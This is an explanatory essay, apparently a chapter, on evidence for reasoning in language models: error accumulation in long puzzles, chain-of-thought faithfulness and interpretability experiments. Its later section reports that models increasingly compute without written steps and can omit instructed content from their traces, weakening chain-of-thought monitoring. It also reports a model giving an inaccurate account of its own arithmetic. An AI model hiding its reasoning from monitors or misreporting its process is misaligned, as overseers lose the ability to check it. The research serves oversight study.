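Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy stays constant during a long task. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total, so there was nothing to plan. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without chain of thought, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group they tested, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

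The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made, even when the history was the same length. Reasoning models from the same family didn't show this effect, so it probably doesn't explain the collapse of the reasoning models in Apple's study. However, the experiment didn't test whether mistakes within a single long trace have the same effect.

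Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the formula for independent errors fitted their data badly. They propose that the network gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that these small disturbances build up until one is large enough to change the output. Their formula has two adjustable parameters, a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it predicts that accuracy $a$ depends on the length of the task $c$ as follows:

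$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

The table compares this with independent errors, using $r = 0.0001$ and choosing an error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length of task | Independent errors | Accumulated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

Accumulated noise barely affects accuracy on short tasks, but lowers it quickly as tasks get longer. A sudden drop in accuracy can therefore come from a gradual process, and doesn't have to mean that the model has reached the limit of its reasoning ability.

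Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they supplied a simple rule for choosing the disk, which is to write the move number in binary and count from the right to the first 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, and the formula described the fall well. They infer that small random errors caused the collapse, rather than a failure of reasoning. The good fit is only modest evidence for this, because a version in which noise grew more slowly with length fitted about as well.

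Raju and Netrapalli's formula failed completely in only one case. It didn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition until the prompt prescribed a method of adding. They suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, it wasn't applying one general procedure, which is closer to what Apple's researchers had claimed.

The errors can also cluster on particular moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) supplied the best strategy for each puzzle and asked for each move in a separate request that contained only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move. Voting can nearly eliminate such errors. If five independent votes are each wrong 8% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 0.5% of the time.

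In Checker Jumping, the models made almost no mistakes on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting makes such cases worse, since the wrong move usually wins. Pushkin and Abbé therefore had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. These are the success rates for GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting:

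| Checkers of each colour | Moves needed | Voting on single moves | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 failed every time with 15 checkers of each colour but almost always succeeded with 16, so length can't explain the failures. The difficult moves also differed from model to model, so they probably reflect weaknesses of particular models rather than especially hard parts of the puzzle. The results in the last column depend on a scaffold that checks for disagreement, so they measure more than the model's own ability.

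### Whether an error in execution is a failure to reason

Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They argue that the models Apple tested had the right plan for the Tower of Hanoi, because the models followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. This would also explain why supplying the algorithm made no difference, since the models already had it.

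Mirzadeh, one of the study's two lead authors, drew a different conclusion from the same result. In a message that Marcus quotes, Mirzadeh accepts that people have limits too, but says that the models' process, judging by their traces, is "not logical and intelligent". (That assumes the traces show the process.)

To check that the result wasn't specific to a famous algorithm, Shojaee and colleagues also supplied an algorithm for Checker Jumping, and again saw no improvement. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the algorithm has no rule for choosing the right move. It tries each possible move in turn and goes back after reaching a dead end, so a model following it would still have to search for the solution. Unlike Pushkin and Abbé's test, this one doesn't isolate execution.

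Execution errors can't account for all the failures. The models Apple tested also collapsed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24. At 99.9% accuracy per move, execution errors would spoil only about 1% and 2% of attempts, respectively. The models more probably failed to find a solution, which is a failure of planning. The short puzzles therefore provide the strongest evidence against the models' reasoning, although the long Tower of Hanoi received most of the attention.

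Chan and Lawsen both emphasise that the models could write a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so producing one reveals little about reasoning. They compare it to a student who asks to use software in an exam on integration. They are right about this puzzle, so a fairer test would use one with unfamiliar rules and ask the model for both a program and a list of moves. If the program worked but the list was wrong, the model would have found a method and failed to carry it out.

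People have trouble with long procedures too. Chan doubts that anyone should have to write out 1,023 moves by hand to prove that they can reason, and would write a script instead. Marcus concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks, but replies that people invented computers to do such jobs reliably, and that a machine with gigabytes of memory doesn't have the same excuse. That is a good reason to check a model's results on long jobs, but not to conclude that the model can't reason, unless Marcus would say the same about the people who fail.

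Much of the remaining dispute depends on how reasoning is defined. If it means applying a procedure reliably whatever the size of the problem, the models Apple tested failed, whether the cause was noise or a lack of understanding. If it means having internal states that serve as premises and conclusions, a mistake on move 40 is weak evidence against it. Apple's results are good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't be trusted with long procedures, but they don't establish that those models had no general method.

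### Whether newer models still collapse

Bubeck attributes Apple's results to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He told Quanta Magazine that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue", and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. The article includes no test results for this claim, and Bubeck's employer makes those newer models.

Execution did improve a great deal before GPT-5.5. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a reasoning model could look up and add in a single answer while staying at least 80% accurate:

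| Model | Steps |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

If errors were independent, this would correspond to about 99.8% accuracy per step for Gemini and 99.99% for GPT-5. But addition is easier to split into parts than the Tower of Hanoi, because the numbers can be added in any order, while each move of a disk depends on all the moves before it.

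Pushkin and Abbé found that GPT-5.2, a fairly recent model, still had some trouble with Apple's puzzles even when it had the right strategy. Their results can't refute Bubeck's claim, because GPT-5.2 came before GPT-5.5 and they ran it at a low reasoning setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the planning tasks that Corrêa and colleagues wrote makes his claim more plausible, but those tasks didn't measure how accuracy changes as a single puzzle gets larger.

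Kambhampati calls the limit that Apple found an "inference horizon", meaning how far a model can imitate the steps it learned in training. The horizon has moved further out in newer models, though unevenly. He therefore makes a different prediction, that a model could solve every puzzle size in Apple's study and still collapse on larger ones.

Rerunning the study with much larger puzzles that still fit within the output limit could separate the two views. If Bubeck is right, accuracy should fall only as fast as expected from the model's error rate on individual moves, and the traces shouldn't become shorter just before it falls. If Kambhampati is right, the same collapse should appear at a larger size. Nobody can yet calculate that size in advance. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict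 reliability over many steps.

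## Judging the reasoning a model writes down

Both sides of the dispute over Apple's puzzles treated reasoning traces as evidence. Mirzadeh judged from the traces that the models' process was not logical, while Chan pointed to passages where a model wrote that the task would take too many tokens. Both assumed that the traces were faithful. A trace is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer.

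A model's written reasoning raises three separate questions, and the answer can be yes to one and no to another. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. The first question is whether the model gets such products right more often when it writes the steps. The second is whether the steps cause the answer, so that changing 340 to 350 would change 408 to 418. The third is whether the steps describe what the network computed, so that it really multiplied 17 by 20 when it wrote that line.

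Testers find out whether writing out the reasoning helps by forbidding the trace, or by cutting it short and making the model answer at once. They find out whether a step causes the answer by altering the step and checking whether the answer changes. It is harder to test whether the trace means what it appears to mean. Testers can plant a hint in the question and check whether the trace mentions it, compare the trace with a procedure whose rules they know, or replace the trace with irrelevant text and see whether the model does just as well.

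### Dots and swapped mazes

The large gains from chain of thought on word problems show that writing a trace often helps, but it may help even if the words mean nothing. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that a row of dots did no better than no trace. Two years later, researchers at New York University reported that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought, according to Quanta Magazine. A dot carries no information about the problem, but it gives the network another round of computation. William Merrill, one of the New York researchers, told the magazine that "there's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense". The two results are compatible, because Wei and colleagues only prompted an existing model to write dots, and a model may need training before it can use them.

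Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with traces that a program could check line by line. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Their traces came from A\*, a standard search method that repeatedly explores the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g$ is the number of steps from the start, and $h$ is the distance to the goal, counted in rows and columns as if there were no walls. A cell 5 steps from the start, 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal, has a value of 5 + 7 = 12. The trace lists every cell that the search considers or finishes with, along with its $g$ and $h$.

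The researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its A\* trace and a correct path. They trained other models on the same mazes and paths, but gave each maze the trace from a different one. These are the shares of new mazes that the models solved:

| Mazes in training | Mazes in the test | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Same kind | 79.9% | 83.3% |
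| No loops | No loops, long corridors | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| No loops | Cave-like | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same kind | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Cave-like | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given. Yet a model trained on paths alone solved only 10.0% of the loop-free mazes, so training with traces helped a lot even when their content was irrelevant. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one. As they increased the share of swapped traces, accuracy fell at first and then recovered.

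This shows that a model can solve mazes without meaningful traces, but not that a model trained on correct traces doesn't use them, because they are different networks. When the model trained on correct traces solved a loop-free maze of the familiar kind, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time, even though a single wrong line made a trace invalid. Valmeekam and colleagues are too strict in treating any figure below 100% as a sign that valid traces don't reliably accompany correct solutions.

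Their results on harder mazes are better evidence. They trained a model on mazes with A\* traces of up to 3,500 tokens and tested it on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500. It solved 16.2% of these, and only about half of its correct solutions came with a valid trace. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model trained on mazes with random walls and correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but lowered its share of valid traces from 81.1% to 43.4%. Reasoning models like R1-Zero are trained in a similar way, with rewards that don't depend on whether the intermediate steps are right.

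### Altering one step

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses its own trace is to change part of it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how far the model still favoured the correct answer over the best wrong one. If $m$ is that margin, their score is

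$$100 \times \frac{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{altered}}}{|m_{\text{original}}|}$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A score of 0 means the mistake did not change the margin, and a negative score means the model favoured the right answer more strongly with the mistake in its working than without it.

They tested three fairly old models with between 6.7 and 9 billion parameters. On GSM8K word problems, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both scored above 96, which means they depended heavily on their traces. On a set of logic problems, Llama scored 84.3, DeepSeek-Coder 20.6 and Gemma-2-9B −52.5. Gemma answered 99% of those problems correctly, evidently without needing the steps it wrote. Models can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on their traces, so one model's results are a poor guide to another's. The scores may exaggerate how much a single step matters,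 because the model also lost all the later steps.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored individual steps in much larger models, and a revised version of the study includes models from 2026. They cut the trace off after a step, prompted the model for its final result, and measured the probability of the answer it had given after its full trace. Then they slightly changed the numbers in the step and measured again. They made this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

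$$\text{score} = \frac{|p_1 - p_1'| + |p_2 - p_2'|}{2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_1'$ are the probabilities with the original and the altered step when the earlier steps are intact, and $p_2$ and $p_2'$ are the corresponding probabilities when the earlier steps are altered. Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.90 with the earlier steps intact, and from 0.60 to 0.25 with them altered. The score is 0.20. The second comparison detects steps that the model didn't strictly need but that could have led it to the answer if the earlier steps had been wrong.

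Zhao and colleagues call a reasoning step decorative if it has little effect on the answer, which they define as a score of 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these decorative steps were self-checks. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers before a self-check but left the check itself correct, and the model didn't follow the check and gave a wrong answer. So a passage that reads like a model catching its own mistake may have no effect on its answer.

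However, the score measures only how a step affects the answer the model gives when it has to answer immediately. An early step that sets up the right equation can be essential to everything the model writes next, but it will score close to zero if the model can't yet answer with or without it. Later steps did score higher on average, as we would expect if the method misses such indirect effects. The researchers accept that the method may not capture every causal route.

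They also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and found that accuracy barely fell. The model may still have needed those steps when it wrote the trace, because once a trace contains the result of a calculation, the working behind it is no longer needed.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened traces and then gave it new MATH problems. It wrote 488 tokens on average, down from 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (They call this a 66% reduction, but 488 is about two-thirds of 732, so the reduction is one-third.) At least a third of what the model used to write was therefore unnecessary.

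### Hints that the trace leaves out

A tester can plant a hint to check whether a trace leaves out something that affected the answer. The tester adds a sentence such as "An expert thinks the answer is B" to the question, then checks whether the model switches to B and whether its trace mentions the expert. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) credits this design to studies from 2023 and 2025, which found that models often follow the hint without mentioning it. The tester also has to ask the question without the hint, because the hint didn't change the answer if the model would have chosen B anyway.

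Du and colleagues also measured whether the trace still made any difference once there was a hint. At each step, they had the model continue 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed this rate by more than 10 percentage points. They asked the model whether the author of a story had behaved badly, using 100 stories in which most readers thought the author had. They then added a hint that the author had done nothing wrong.

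Qwen3-1.7B sided with the author 37% of the time without the hint and 95% of the time with it. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. With the hint, the model was usually set to give its final answer from the start, whatever reasoning it then wrote.

A trace that leaves out a hint that changed the answer is an incomplete account of what produced that answer, though the considerations it does mention may still have played a part. Hints are an unusually hard test for faithfulness, because a model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out. Du and colleagues cite research by Scott Emmons and others that found traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to solve the problem. An unmentioned hint on an easy question is therefore weak evidence about the traces models write for difficult proofs.

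### Steps that look important

People who read a trace usually look for the moment when the model found the solution or went wrong. Du and colleagues tested whether the text reveals such moments. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second exposed a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%, although the two remarks look equally important.

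The judges in this study were language models, and most of the traces came from small models with their reasoning mode switched off. Only 1.8% of the smallest model's steps in the mathematics problems were consequential. Judges without special training were poor at finding consequential steps. The researchers then trained judges on thousands of measured steps and looked at the 0.5% of steps each judge ranked highest. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, 55–60% of these steps were consequential, compared with only 8–16% in traces that ended in a right answer. Most of the apparent breakthroughs the trained judges picked out therefore made little difference. People might do better, but there is no obvious reason to assume so.

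A step counts as consequential only if the model might well have gone wrong without it, so the other 98% of steps could still have been necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model working out a logical expression one part at a time. Every part is necessary, but the model would get each one right on every attempt, so no step changes its chance of success. The same steps could score highly on Zhao and colleagues' measure, which tests what happens when someone puts wrong numbers into them. Anyone who says that a certain share of a trace is unimportant needs to say which measure they mean.

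### The case against calling traces thoughts

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop describing traces as reasoning or thinking. Models learn from text that people wrote, so their traces would sound like someone working through a problem however the models reached their answers. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so it does not specifically favor valid steps. The swapped mazes show that traces can help without being correct, and the group reports similar results for Llama and Qwen models trained to answer questions in ordinary language.

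They also object to treating a long trace as a sign of effort. They gave a model trained on complicated mazes some grids with only open space around the start and the goal. A\* needs very little work to solve these, but the model often wrote extremely long traces and in many cases reached its length limit.

Their alternative is to think of a trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, a useful addition $A$ is any text for which

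$$P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T + A) > P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T)$$

$A$ can satisfy this formula without making sense to a reader. The phrase "Let's think step by step" did so in 2022, though it contains no information about the problem. This fits Kambhampati's view that models mostly do approximate retrieval, since the right words could make a good answer easier to retrieve. But the formula is also compatible with ordinary reasoning, since writing down a correct intermediate result also makes the right answer more likely.

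Kambhampati and colleagues are less convincing about the "aha moment", a passage in which DeepSeek's model appeared to have a sudden insight. They say a model has no internal state that could change suddenly, because each round of computation differs from the last only by one more token of text. But the network computes its internal activity from that text, and a short addition can change the activity a lot. The remark about point A, for example, made the final answer far more likely. They are right that the word "aha" alone isn't evidence of such a change.

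Critics can reply that most of this evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks. The maze models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and had never seen ordinary language. A frontier model has learned how words are used, so the meaning of its trace could affect its answer, which wasn't possible for the maze models. Valmeekam and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 8 billion parameters, which is still small. Zhao and colleagues' models had up to 1.1 trillion parameters, so the decorative steps, at least, aren't limited to small models. Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the leading commercial models, because the companies hide the raw traces.

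A model may also have reasoned even if its written trace is unfaithful. If it multiplies 17 by 24 in one way and writes down another, the trace is misleading, but the model has still done the multiplication. Kambhampati and colleagues' main claim is about the text, and they explicitly leave aside whether it shows human-like reasoning. Their experiments don't support the conclusion that models can't reason, although some people cite the work as proof of it.

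People misreport their reasons too. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, and say that the explanations people give after a decision serve to teach or convince a listener and may reveal little about how they reached it. This is a good reason not to demand perfect self-knowledge from a model before granting that it reasons. But it doesn't make traces any more trustworthy, and the comparison suits the summaries that companies display better than it suits raw traces. A raw trace comes before the answer, so it is more like the rough working someone does on paper. Secretly changing a number in that working would often change the person's answer, but many of the steps that Zhao and colleagues altered had almost no effect on the model's answer.

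Traces can be useful without being fully faithful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading them for signs that a model intends to misbehave, while accepting that some misbehaviour will be missed. A monitor that catches half of all attempts is still useful. The claim that a model reached its answer by the steps it wrote needs stronger evidence, because even a trace that reveals a bad intention may not describe how the model solved a problem.

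### Hard problems with no written steps

Models have recently become much better at solving problems without writing anything down first. In December 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). One of these properties is models' limited ability to solve problems without writing out the steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

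These times estimate how hard the problems are for people. They don't show that the network went through 40 minutes' worth of steps, since it may have recognised a problem or found a shortcut. But earlier models had presumably seen many of the same published problems, so recall alone doesn't easily explain such a large improvement.

The institute also asked models to leave particular content out of their traces. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still had difficulty doing it consistently over tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网科技, the finding applies only to models that received explicit instructions, and the institute gives no figures for how often models omit content in ordinary use. Still, the absence of a consideration from a trace is now weaker evidence that it played no part in the answer.

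The ability to work without a trace seems to come largely from pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that it improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is the exponential of the average prediction loss:

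$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L(\theta)/N}$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the forum writer draganover (2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between low perplexity and the ability to work things out internally. A plausible explanation is that ordinary text often gives a result without the working, so a model has to do some of the working internally to predict the result well. The correlation alone can't establish this, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger. Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a network's design also improve this ability, and that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write in their traces.

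These findings weaken traces as evidence both for and against reasoning. If a model can solve a problem without writing anything, a clear and correct trace doesn't show that it followed those steps. A confused or irrelevant trace doesn't show that the model failed to reason either, because the useful computation may have happened inside the network. The results also count against the idea that models need a trace to help them recall what they know, at least on problems of this difficulty.

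Traces are more informative about problems that a model can't solve without them. If a model solves 85% of a set of problems with a trace and 80% without one, its traces reveal little about how it solves them. If it solves only 10% without one, writing the trace must help, and testers can alter individual steps to find out whether the model needs their content or only the extra computation. But as models solve harder problems without a trace, there will be fewer problems on which a trace makes this much difference.

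## Looking for reasoning inside the network

If a model solves a problem without writing anything down, any reasoning it does must happen inside the network. Anyone who has the model's parameters can record every number the network computes, but it is hard to work out what those numbers mean.

A network processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer takes a long list of numbers, adjusts it and passes it on, and the last list determines the prediction. These lists are the network's internal activity. If a model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying that state as Texas, something in the lists should represent Texas, even if the word never appears in the text.

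### Reading information and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from this activity. To build one for Texas, a researcher runs the model on thousands of sentences, some of which imply Texas, and records the activity $h$ at one layer. The researcher labels each recording yes or no, then adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until this formula gives values near 1 for yes and near 0 for no:

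$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The last step is to test the probe on new sentences. If it is usually right, the layer probably contains information about Texas.

But the probe may have learned the answer itself, for example by memorising which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. In a control task, the researcher gives the inputs random labels, which a probe should be able to learn only by memorising them. The measure of interest is the difference:

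$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, and another scores 90% and 55%. The second is better evidence, although its accuracy is lower.

A control has to account for the simpler cue a probe might rely on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether activity copied from a written chain of thought would help a model answer directly. Activity from early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among recordings from the same position, which kept the link between position and label intact. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average margin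 was 0.284, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Control tasks can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe learned random labels with 74% accuracy, although another test had suggested that the probe itself contributed little.

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares unused information to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. In the paper it summarizes, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues gave a Claude model a passage in Spanish and found a pattern for "Spanish" in its activity whatever the task was. They then replaced it with the pattern for "French". When the task was to name a famous author in the passage's language,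 the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The model therefore depended on the pattern to name the author but not to continue the passage, although the pattern was equally readable in both cases.

Replacing the pattern was a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes part of the model's activity at a chosen layer, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the output with a prediction. The simplest version is to switch a pattern off, but a wrong answer may then mean only that the change damaged the network. Replacing it with another pattern gives better evidence, because general damage is unlikely to produce the specific new answer the researcher predicted.

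### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small commercial models. The model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked this out in two steps or memorised a similar sentence.

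The researchers considered individual neurons hard to interpret because one neuron often seems to perform several unrelated functions. They therefore trained a replacement model that imitates part of the original using 30 million "features", each active only occasionally and often for a recognisable concept. To label a feature, they read the texts that activated it. They then grouped similar features by hand and traced how the groups affected one another. On this prompt, the Dallas features activated Texas features, the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital, and together these led to "Austin".

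That diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they turned down the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model produced the names of other state capitals. When they turned down the capital-naming features, the model produced words that weren't capitals. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model produced "Sacramento".

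Texas therefore passed the test proposed earlier for internal premises, because it was the conclusion of one step and a premise of the next. On this prompt, the model meets the definition of inference as the right kind of causal dependence between internal states. The result doesn't show that the model meets Boghossian's requirement, which is that it draws the conclusion because the premises seem to support it.

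Some Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly, without going through Texas. The answer therefore came partly from two steps and partly from a direct association, so reasoning and memory can both contribute to the same answer.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of what the network did for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even those accounts cover only a small part of the network's computation. The study therefore shows that internal steps occur, but not how often. The failed attempts aren't evidence against reasoning, since the tool may have missed the steps.

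Another possible weakness is that people supplied the labels. One of the "Texas" features, for example, responds to text about the state's law and government. But the researchers fixed the labels and groups before measuring the interventions' effects, and a badly mislabelled group would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento".

### From one prompt to fifty

Gurnee and colleagues tested newer models and relied less on hand labelling. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in activity affects the final layer, at the same token or a later one, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

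$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same or a later position. The researchers used $J_\ell$ to calculate, for each token in the vocabulary, the pattern that makes the model more likely to write that token. Each pattern is therefore labeled with a token, but the method can miss concepts that take several tokens to write.

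Researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. A pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the network, and replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers then tried 50 two-step prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The predicted answer became the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are much better evidence than a few chosen successes.

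The showcase examples still look better than the average result. Replacing "France" with "China" inside the network changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, as if all three questions drew on one shared representation. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when applied at double strength.

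A successful swap might also have a simpler explanation. The pattern for France might already contain some of the pattern for Paris, so that replacing the country also replaces the answer. To test this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, as we would expect if the model works out the country first.

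Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports reproducing the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Because of the difference in depth, he thinks it unlikely that a model combines a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" in parallel, without first identifying France. But on some of the Qwen prompts he examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate, so it is less certain that the model took two separate steps there. He also expects the method to miss some concepts and produce false positives.

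Longer calculations give clearer evidence that models work through steps in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 peaked at successively later layers, and interventions confirmed the order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models generally answer multi-step questions in such a neat sequence.

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the strongest of these patterns throughout a band of layers in Sonnet 4.5. The model's accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, but it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative. Its performance on school-level word problems fell much less when it could write out its steps. This suggests a written trace can store intermediate results the network would otherwise have to hold internally, even if some sentences in the trace don't contribute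 to the answer.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features computed an approximate sum, near 92. Another computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two gives 95.

When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same two routes. The model was right that the final digits mattered, but the researchers found no carrying. Their tools could have missed it, though the rough estimate makes carrying unnecessary. A model learns to explain addition from explanations people have written, while training separately shapes how it adds, so its explanation needn't match its method.

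A model can explain a sum wrongly and still have done more than remember the answer. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995, which the model predicted. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had memorised single-digit sums, as many people do, but it also used them outside arithmetic exercises.

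### Controlling or tracing the training data

Researchers who train a small model from scratch know everything in its training data. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with invented word problems, such as finding the number of backpacks in a school's film studio. To keep the arithmetic simple, the numbers ran from 0 to 22 and then started again, so 17 + 13 was 7. The harder set allowed at least 90 trillion solution templates, far more than a model with about 100 million parameters could memorise. The researchers also tested the model only on templates that were not in the training data.

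The model reached 99% accuracy on new problems of familiar lengths and could also solve longer ones. In the harder set, the training problems had up to 21 operations and the longer test problems had 28 to 32. Probes suggested that before writing anything, the model had worked out which quantities it would need. Probes alone couldn't show that it used this information, but its solutions almost never included unnecessary calculations, which would be hard to avoid without knowing which quantities were needed.

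This was good early evidence that a language model can learn a procedure. However, the model was trained on only one kind of problem, and the researchers were careful not to apply their findings directly to models like GPT-4.

Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how much each document in a sample of a model's training data had influenced particular answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematics problems, the most influential ones usually didn't contain the answer, but they often showed how to solve similar problems, with formulas or code. A document that influenced the answer to one problem also tended to influence the answers to others of the same type.

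This is evidence against the idea that models only retrieve stored answers, but they could still be retrieving a method. The estimates are approximate, and a document outside the sample could have contained an answer. They also don't show what the network does with a new problem, only which texts shaped the model.

### Two steps or a shortcut

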